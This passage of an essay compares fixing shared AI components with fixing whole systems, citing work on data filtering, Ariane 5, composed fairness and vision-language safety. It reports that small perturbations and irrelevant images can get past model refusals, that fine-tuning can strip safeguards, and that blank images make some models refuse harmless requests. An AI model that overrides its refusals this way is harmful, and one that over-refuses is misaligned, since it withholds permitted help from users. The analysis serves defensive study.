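The integrator therefore has to recompute every stored embedding, which it can do only if it has kept the original documents. It must also retrain any classifier that uses the embeddings, reset cut-off scores and repeat its tests. Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues note in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* that AI supply chains lack the modularity and redundancy of conventional ones. Embeddings are a good example, since two encoders with the same purpose are rarely interchangeable, whereas a manufacturer can often replace a standard bolt with one from another supplier. FARE is a partial exception because its designers kept its embeddings close to CLIP's. An image search engine that switched from CLIP to FARE might be able to keep its stored embeddings, but it would need to check that small differences did not change the results.

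Little direct evidence shows how quickly products adopt repaired components, but indirect evidence suggests that many are slow. Old encoders still dominate downloads on Hugging Face, and research cited in *When Models Meet Users* found that later maintenance of models there increasingly concerns documentation and settings rather than weights. Following the security advice to request one specific saved version of a model can also delay repairs, because the integrator keeps that version's faults until someone upgrades.

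### A safety element out of context

Carmakers have a method for using safety-related parts that were developed without a specific vehicle in mind. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, calls such a part a "safety element out of context". The part's maker writes down its assumptions about how a vehicle will use the part and develops the part to meet them. The company that installs it must check that those assumptions hold in its own vehicle. For example, the maker of a brake controller might assume that the car will respond to a fault signal within 50 milliseconds. If the car takes 80 milliseconds, the carmaker has to change the car, change the controller or show that the difference is safe.

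A similar statement for a CLIP-style image encoder might look like the one below. The figures come from the tests by An and colleagues and by Schlarmann and colleagues described earlier. A real statement would need figures for the exact version being offered.

| Subject | What the maker assumes or reports | What the integrator must check |
|---|---|---|
| Use | The product sorts or searches photographs using a fixed list of categories. | Test every category. If users can enter any query, or the encoder feeds a language model, test the finished product on realistic requests. |
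| Images | The images are everyday photographs. The maker has not tested scanned pages, medical images or satellite images. | Measure accuracy on a labelled sample of the product's own images. |
| People | In searches for occupations, the average gender skew (MaxSkew) was 0.335. | Set an acceptable limit, then measure the skew on the product's own images and queries. |
| Attackers | Outsiders cannot submit images. Changes of 4/255 to each colour value cut a chat assistant's average score from 76.2 to 1.0. | Find out who can submit images. If outsiders can, add a defence and test it. |
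| Attachment | The weights stay frozen, and the product uses the final embedding. | After fine-tuning, or if the product uses an earlier layer, repeat the maker's tests. |
| Consequences | A person reviews any result that could affect someone's safety, job or legal rights. | Identify these results and test whether reviewers catch errors. |
| Versions | The statement applies only to the file with the listed hash. The maker emails registered users about faults and new versions. | Register, record which version produced each embedding, and keep the original images. |

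Suppose an online marketplace wants to use this encoder to search photographs that sellers upload. The assumption about attackers would be false, because any seller could submit a manipulated image. The marketplace could switch to a more robust encoder such as FARE, but it would then have to repeat the other checks.

This approach doesn't require the maker to know who its users are, and it gives the integrator specific conditions to test instead of a general warning. It would work less well for encoders than for car parts, because "everyday photographs" is a much vaguer condition than a response time in milliseconds, and an encoder's bias can differ greatly between kinds of photograph. The maker can also list only the assumptions it has thought of, and the maker of a free encoder has no obligation to write such a statement. If the marketplace later sells its search tool to other companies,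 it will need to write a new statement, because the encoder maker's statement doesn't cover the parts the marketplace added.

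## Whether to fix the shared part or the whole system

A component's maker and its integrators can both address a fault, but researchers disagree about where most of the effort should go. McDermid, Jia and Habli describe two traditions in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025). Traditional safety engineers assess a system in its context of use, such as a self-driving car on certain roads at certain speeds, which favours work on the finished product. People who work on the safety of large language models usually study properties that matter in any use, such as whether a model will produce harmful content, and this favours work on the shared part.

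### The case for the shared part

Fixing a shared component can make many products safer, as a robust replacement for CLIP's image encoder did for LLaVA and OpenFlamingo. The component's maker also has the training data and the people who know the model best, and can change some things an integrator can't, such as how a tokenizer's vocabulary is chosen before training.

The best time to act on open components is before release. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a warning from the International AI Safety Report that nobody can withdraw every copy of a model once the public can download its weights.

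Some faults are also very hard to remove later. Rathi and Radford (2026) argue in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that any capability a base model has learned is hard to remove. Developers usually train a finished model to refuse certain requests, or try to erase the knowledge by further training, but a small amount of fine-tuning can often restore the capability. Both research teams tried removing the relevant text from the pretraining data instead.

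O'Brien and colleagues wanted models that lacked knowledge relevant to biological weapons, and used a public set of fairly harmless biology questions as a stand-in for that knowledge. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. One filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents. In another version, a small classifier checked some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training. The filtered models knew much less about the target subject than unfiltered ones and did about as well on unrelated subjects.

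The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining.

A test with harmless data matters more to most integrators. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia text, circuit breaking, a leading safeguard of the second kind, quickly stopped working. The filtered models' scores on the biology questions did not change. An integrator can therefore remove a maker's safeguard by accident, but is much less likely to accidentally give a model knowledge it never had.

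Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about 1/30. Both methods worked better on larger models. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

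These results apply to knowledge, but many faults in shared components are not about knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as toxic language. CLIP's gender skew looks more like a tendency, since the associations behind it probably come from a great many captions. Choosing better training data may still reduce the skew, but deleting a few topics probably would not.

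Filtering also fails if the product supplies the missing information. The filtered models answered the biology questions well when the prompt included a passage with the answer, so an integrator that adds web search could undo much of the maker's filtering. A maker also has to choose one set of training data for everybody, and a base model trained without medical texts would be of little use to a company building a tool for nurses.

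### The case for the whole system

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that most safety questions have no answer until someone specifies where and how people will use a model. One of their examples is phishing, in which a criminal emails someone a link to a malicious page. The email may mention only an urgent deadline at work. The language model that writes it has no access to the page, so it could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences placed where attacks arrive. For phishing, these defences are email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses.

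The same reasoning fits some biases. An embedding model that scores certain names lower can keep people from being hired when it ranks résumés, but may do no harm when it groups reports of broken printers. The essay is mainly about misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor think their argument also applies to many cases of bias and manipulated input, "though less strongly", but they don't analyse those cases in full. They accept a few exceptions, such as memorised copyrighted text, where the output is a problem in any context. A reply titled *AI safety is sometimes a model property* objects to blanket rules in either direction, because some interventions make sense in the model and others in the system or its deployment.

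The argument is much older for accidents. *System safety engineering* (2014), a discussion of Nancy Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World*, quotes her principle that safety is "a system property, not a component property". In *Are you sure your software will not kill anyone?*, Leveson explains that accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification, because the components interact in unsafe ways. Engineers can trace a danger in the whole system to the behaviour of particular parts, but they can't conclude that the system is safe by showing that each part is safe by itself.

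Bloomfield and Rushby apply this view to AI in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025). They would treat an AI component as an untrusted black box and have something outside it check its outputs while the product runs. They mention testing for bias by running several copies of a system on slightly different inputs. For example, a résumé tool could score each résumé under two names and send it to a recruiter if the scores differ too much.

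Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that external checks have a weakness too, because a task that needs AI often needs AI to check the result. A checker built on the same image encoder as the product might miss the same manipulated photographs that the product misses. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend checkers that differ from the system they monitor.

### Ariane 5

Leveson's example of a safe component in an unsafe system is the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, on 4 June 1996. The rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence because its inertial reference system, which measured its orientation and movement, failed. Engineers had taken the system's design and software almost unchanged from Ariane 4, where this failure had never occurred.

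The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's official report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), reconstructs what happened. One software function aligned the unit before launch. On Ariane 4, it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that controllers could restart the countdown quickly after a late delay. Ariane 5 had no use for this feature, but the engineers kept it so that both rockets would have the same software.

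Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4. About 37 seconds into the flight sequence, a number related to that speed became too large for the software to convert, and the backup unit shut down. The active unit, which ran the same software, shut down about 0.05 seconds later. It then sent diagnostic data that the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and the sudden turn tore the rocket apart.

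Tests of the whole system could have revealed the problem. The project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit on that path. Engineers simulated complete flights, but with a software substitute instead of the real unit. The Board criticised the assumption that use on Ariane 4, or tests of the unit alone, had shown the unit to be suitable for Ariane 5.

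The case also gives some support to repairing the shared part. Engineers had identified seven variables that could cause this kind of error but protected only four, partly to limit the computer's workload. Protecting the variable that failed would probably have saved the rocket. The specification required the unit to shut down after any such error, even though it could have kept sending its best estimates. The backup unit didn't help because it ran the same software and had the same fault. Similarly, a second image encoder gives little protection if it has the same weaknesses as the first.

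### Fair parts that combine unfairly

Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, show mathematically that fair components can make an unfair system. Their main definition of fairness requires similar people to have similar chances:

|p(u) − p(v)| ≤ D(u, v)

Here p(u) and p(v) are two people's chances of a good outcome, and D(u, v) measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how different the two people are for the task.

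Suppose a website has space for one advertisement. Ana and Beth are equally qualified for a job, so D is 0 for the job advertiser. It bids for each of them 50 per cent of the time. Ana has just moved house and is more likely than Beth to buy furniture, so a furniture shop bids for Ana 60 per cent of the time and for Beth 20 per cent, which is fair for its own task. The shop pays more, so it wins whenever both advertisers bid.

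If p is a person's chance of a bid from the shop and p′ is their chance of a bid from the job advertiser, then:

chance of seeing the job advertisement = (1 − p) × p′

This is 20 per cent for Ana (0.4 × 0.5) and 40 per cent for Beth (0.8 × 0.5). Beth is twice as likely to hear about the job, although the two are equally qualified and each advertiser's system is fair by itself. Dwork and Ilvento prove that this can happen for any two tasks in which people differ, whatever rule the website uses to choose between bids. They don't claim that it happens with every pair of fair systems.

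The website can fix this without changing either advertiser's system by picking one advertiser at random and asking only that one whether to bid. Ana and Beth then each see the job advertisement 25 per cent of the time. But the space stays empty more often. Ana's chance of seeing any advertisement falls from 80 to 55 per cent, and Beth's falls from 60 to 35.

Combining components can also change the average outcomes for groups. Suppose a hiring product uses two tests. Each passes strong applicants 100 per cent of the time, average ones 75 per cent and weak ones 50 per cent. Half of group A is strong and half is weak, while everyone in group B is average. The table shows the share of each group that gets through if the two tests err independently.

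| Rule | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass a single test | 75% | 75% |
| Pass at least one of two tests | 87.5% | 93.75% |
| Pass both tests | 62.5% | 56.25% |

The numbers in the first two rows come from Dwork and Ilvento, and the third follows from the same assumptions. Group B does better under one rule and group A under the other. The integrator chooses the rule, so the maker of a test could not know in advance which group its test would disadvantage.

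Dwork and Ilvento regard this second kind of unfairness as partly a technicality. Under the "at least one" rule, applicants' chances move closer together, since weak applicants now pass 75 per cent of the time and strong ones still pass 100 per cent. The advertising example is more serious because it gives unequal chances to people who should have equal ones.

Their theorems cover components that each make a decision, so they fit a product that combines a résumé ranking with a separate skills test better than one in which an encoder feeds a single classifier. Their practical conclusion is that testing the components separately is not enough to show either that a system is fair or that it is unfair.

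### Refusals that change when a model can see

Chat assistants are a more recent example of a problem that appears only after assembly. A developer may train a language model to refuse harmful requests and then connect it to an image encoder. According to *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (2025), the combined system can be much less safe than the language model alone, and even an irrelevant image may make it answer a request it would otherwise refuse. *VLM-Guard* (2025) describes the same weakness.

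Both papers attribute the problem to the modality gap, a separation between the ways the combined system represents images and text. The language model learned to recognise harmful requests in text, but it distinguishes them less clearly from harmless ones when an image is present. The problem can occur even if the encoder's maker did nothing wrong and the language model passes every text-only safety test.

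The effect can make a system stricter as well as more permissive. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports tests of harmless and harmful requests with and without a blank image. The image clearly changed the models' willingness to refuse in 17 of 22 settings. They became stricter in ten of those, refusing many more harmless requests, and more permissive in the other seven. An integrator can't predict the direction from the general finding, so it has to test its own combination.

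The proposed repairs also apply to the combined system. One narrows the gap while the developer trains the system to connect images with text. *VLM-Guard* instead adjusts the system's internal representations as it runs, using the original language model as a guide. The maker of an image encoder could not carry out either repair alone.

### What an upstream constraint leaves behind

An integrator may remove the fairness that a maker built into a component and still be affected by it. Hopkins and colleagues examine this in their second case study. They assume that the maker trains a base model so that its output barely depends on one sensitive attribute, such as sex. An integrator then fine-tunes the model to make its output barely depend on another, such as age.

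To make the problem solvable, they treat both models as weighted sums of the same features:

base model: f(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + … + wₙφₙ(x)

fine-tuned model: g(x) = r₁φ₁(x) + … + rₙφₙ(x)

The features φ are the base model's embedding of the input x, and fine-tuning changes only the weights, from w to r. The theorem states that:

(ε_g / ε_f) × C₁ ≤ ‖r‖ ≤ η × C₂

Here ε_f and ε_g measure how strongly the base model and the fine-tuned model depend on sex, and η measures how strongly the fine-tuned model depends on age. ‖r‖ is the overall size of the new weights, and C₁ and C₂ depend on the features, the weights and the types of constraint.

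Suppose the integrator is building a medical tool that needs to take sex into account, so it wants to undo the maker's constraint. If ε_f is 0.1 and the integrator raises ε_g to 0.3, the ratio ε_g/ε_f is 3. With C₁ at 0.1 and C₂ at 1, ‖r‖ and η must both be at least 0.3. Under a stricter constraint, with ε_f at 0.05, η would have to be at least 0.6. The integrator could still undo the stricter constraint, but the fine-tuned model would have to depend more on age. These numbers only illustrate the direction of the effect, because the real C₁ and C₂ can change with the weights.

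The integrator could try to keep both ε_g and η small, but Hopkins and colleagues note that this is often impossible in practice because different fairness goals can conflict. Keeping both small would also leave fewer choices of weights, which may reduce accuracy. Hopkins and colleagues call the lasting effect of the maker's choice its "footprint".

They tested the idea on Waterbirds, a collection of pictures of land birds and water birds on land or water backgrounds. The models had to identify the type of bird, and the background served as the sensitive attribute. They trained base models with three kinds of fairness constraint at different strengths, then fine-tuned each with its own fairness constraint. They repeated this with 20 random starting points and trained more than 10,000 models in total.

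Stricter constraints on the base model generally made the fine-tuned models less accurate at a given level of fairness. The maker's constraint affected the range of possible results more than the integrator's did. Applying the same kind of constraint at both stages did not consistently help.

The linear assumption limits how far the theorem applies to real products. The theorem covers an integrator that freezes an encoder and trains a new final layer, and the experiment also fine-tuned only the final layer. Full fine-tuning changes the features themselves and might erase more of the footprint. Steed and colleagues found that debiasing RoBERTa barely affected its later behaviour, but they did not test for this kind of trade-off, so the two results are compatible. Hopkins and colleagues stress that they are not arguing against fairness constraints, since a maker's choice to impose none also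 affects what integrators can do.

### Guarantees from the maker and tests by the integrator

A middle position is that the maker should guarantee certain properties of the component and the integrator should test the assembled product. The Ariane inquiry came close to this when it recommended making every limit on a component's use explicit and running complete simulations with as much real equipment and realistic data as possible. Bloomfield and Rushby, who strongly favour work on the whole system, also want makers to share their safety evidence with application developers.

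A guarantee is useful only if it still holds after integrators use and modify the component as they normally do. The maker of a repaired image encoder could guarantee that its embeddings of a published set of test photographs stay within a stated distance of the old ones, provided nobody changes the weights. The maker of a filtered language model could state how much fine-tuning the filtering withstood and warn that web search can supply what the filtering removed. Makers have much less basis for guaranteeing that a model will stay fair after fine-tuning, or that a language model will keep refusing harmful requests after someone adds an image encoder. They can publish test results on both points and state the assumptions behind them.

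The integrator's tests should use the real component in realistic conditions. Tests of a résumé tool should include the employer's own job descriptions, cut-off scores and file formats. Tests of a chat assistant that accepts photographs should include harmless and harmful requests, with and without images.

Faults can still go undetected under this division. A component with a backdoor may pass both the maker's and the integrator's tests because neither party knows the trigger. Integrators may also treat a narrow guarantee as proof that the whole product is safe, much as the Ariane engineers relied on the unit's earlier record.

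### Costs for small companies and volunteers

Filtering can be affordable for a non-profit. O'Brien and colleagues, some of whom work at the non-profit research group EleutherAI, ran their filters for about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 processors. That is 2,880 processor-hours, or about $8,600 at an assumed price of $3 an hour. A company donated the processors the team used to develop the filters. The team also relied on existing biology datasets and tests that had cost more than $200,000 to make, and a volunteer filtering a different subject might have nothing similar to start from. If the model already exists, its maker would also have to retrain it.

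An integrator's tests can also take a lot of work. Suppose a résumé tool selects 20 per cent of one group and 16 per cent of another. A company would need about 1,440 résumés from each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, by the standard approximation. Running an embedding model on them costs very little, but collecting suitable résumés and interpreting the results takes time and skill that a company with five employees may not have. Testing the same résumés with different names would require fewer résumés, but would detect only bias related to names.

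Sharing the work could save a lot of money. Suppose 100 small companies use the same free encoder, and a thorough security test of it costs each company $20,000, or $2 million altogether. If the maker tested it once for $50,000 and each company spent $3,000 checking its own product, the total would be $350,000. But the companies would get all of the savings, while the maker, who may be a volunteer, would pay $50,000 and earn nothing. A legal duty to provide such tests might lead volunteers to stop publishing components.

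Makers may also have reasons not to look for faults. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a developer that finds a way to misuse its model that it can't prevent would have to admit to knowingly releasing a dangerous product. They recommend that outside organisations with better incentives lead this kind of testing. Outside testing could also help with bias and security faults in free components, if the companies that profit from them or a public body paid for it.

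Such an organisation could begin with the most widely used components. Testing the top 200 models on Hugging Face, which account for about half of all downloads, would cost $10 million at $50,000 each. Companies that use less popular components would still have to pay for their own tests or choose a component that someone has already tested.
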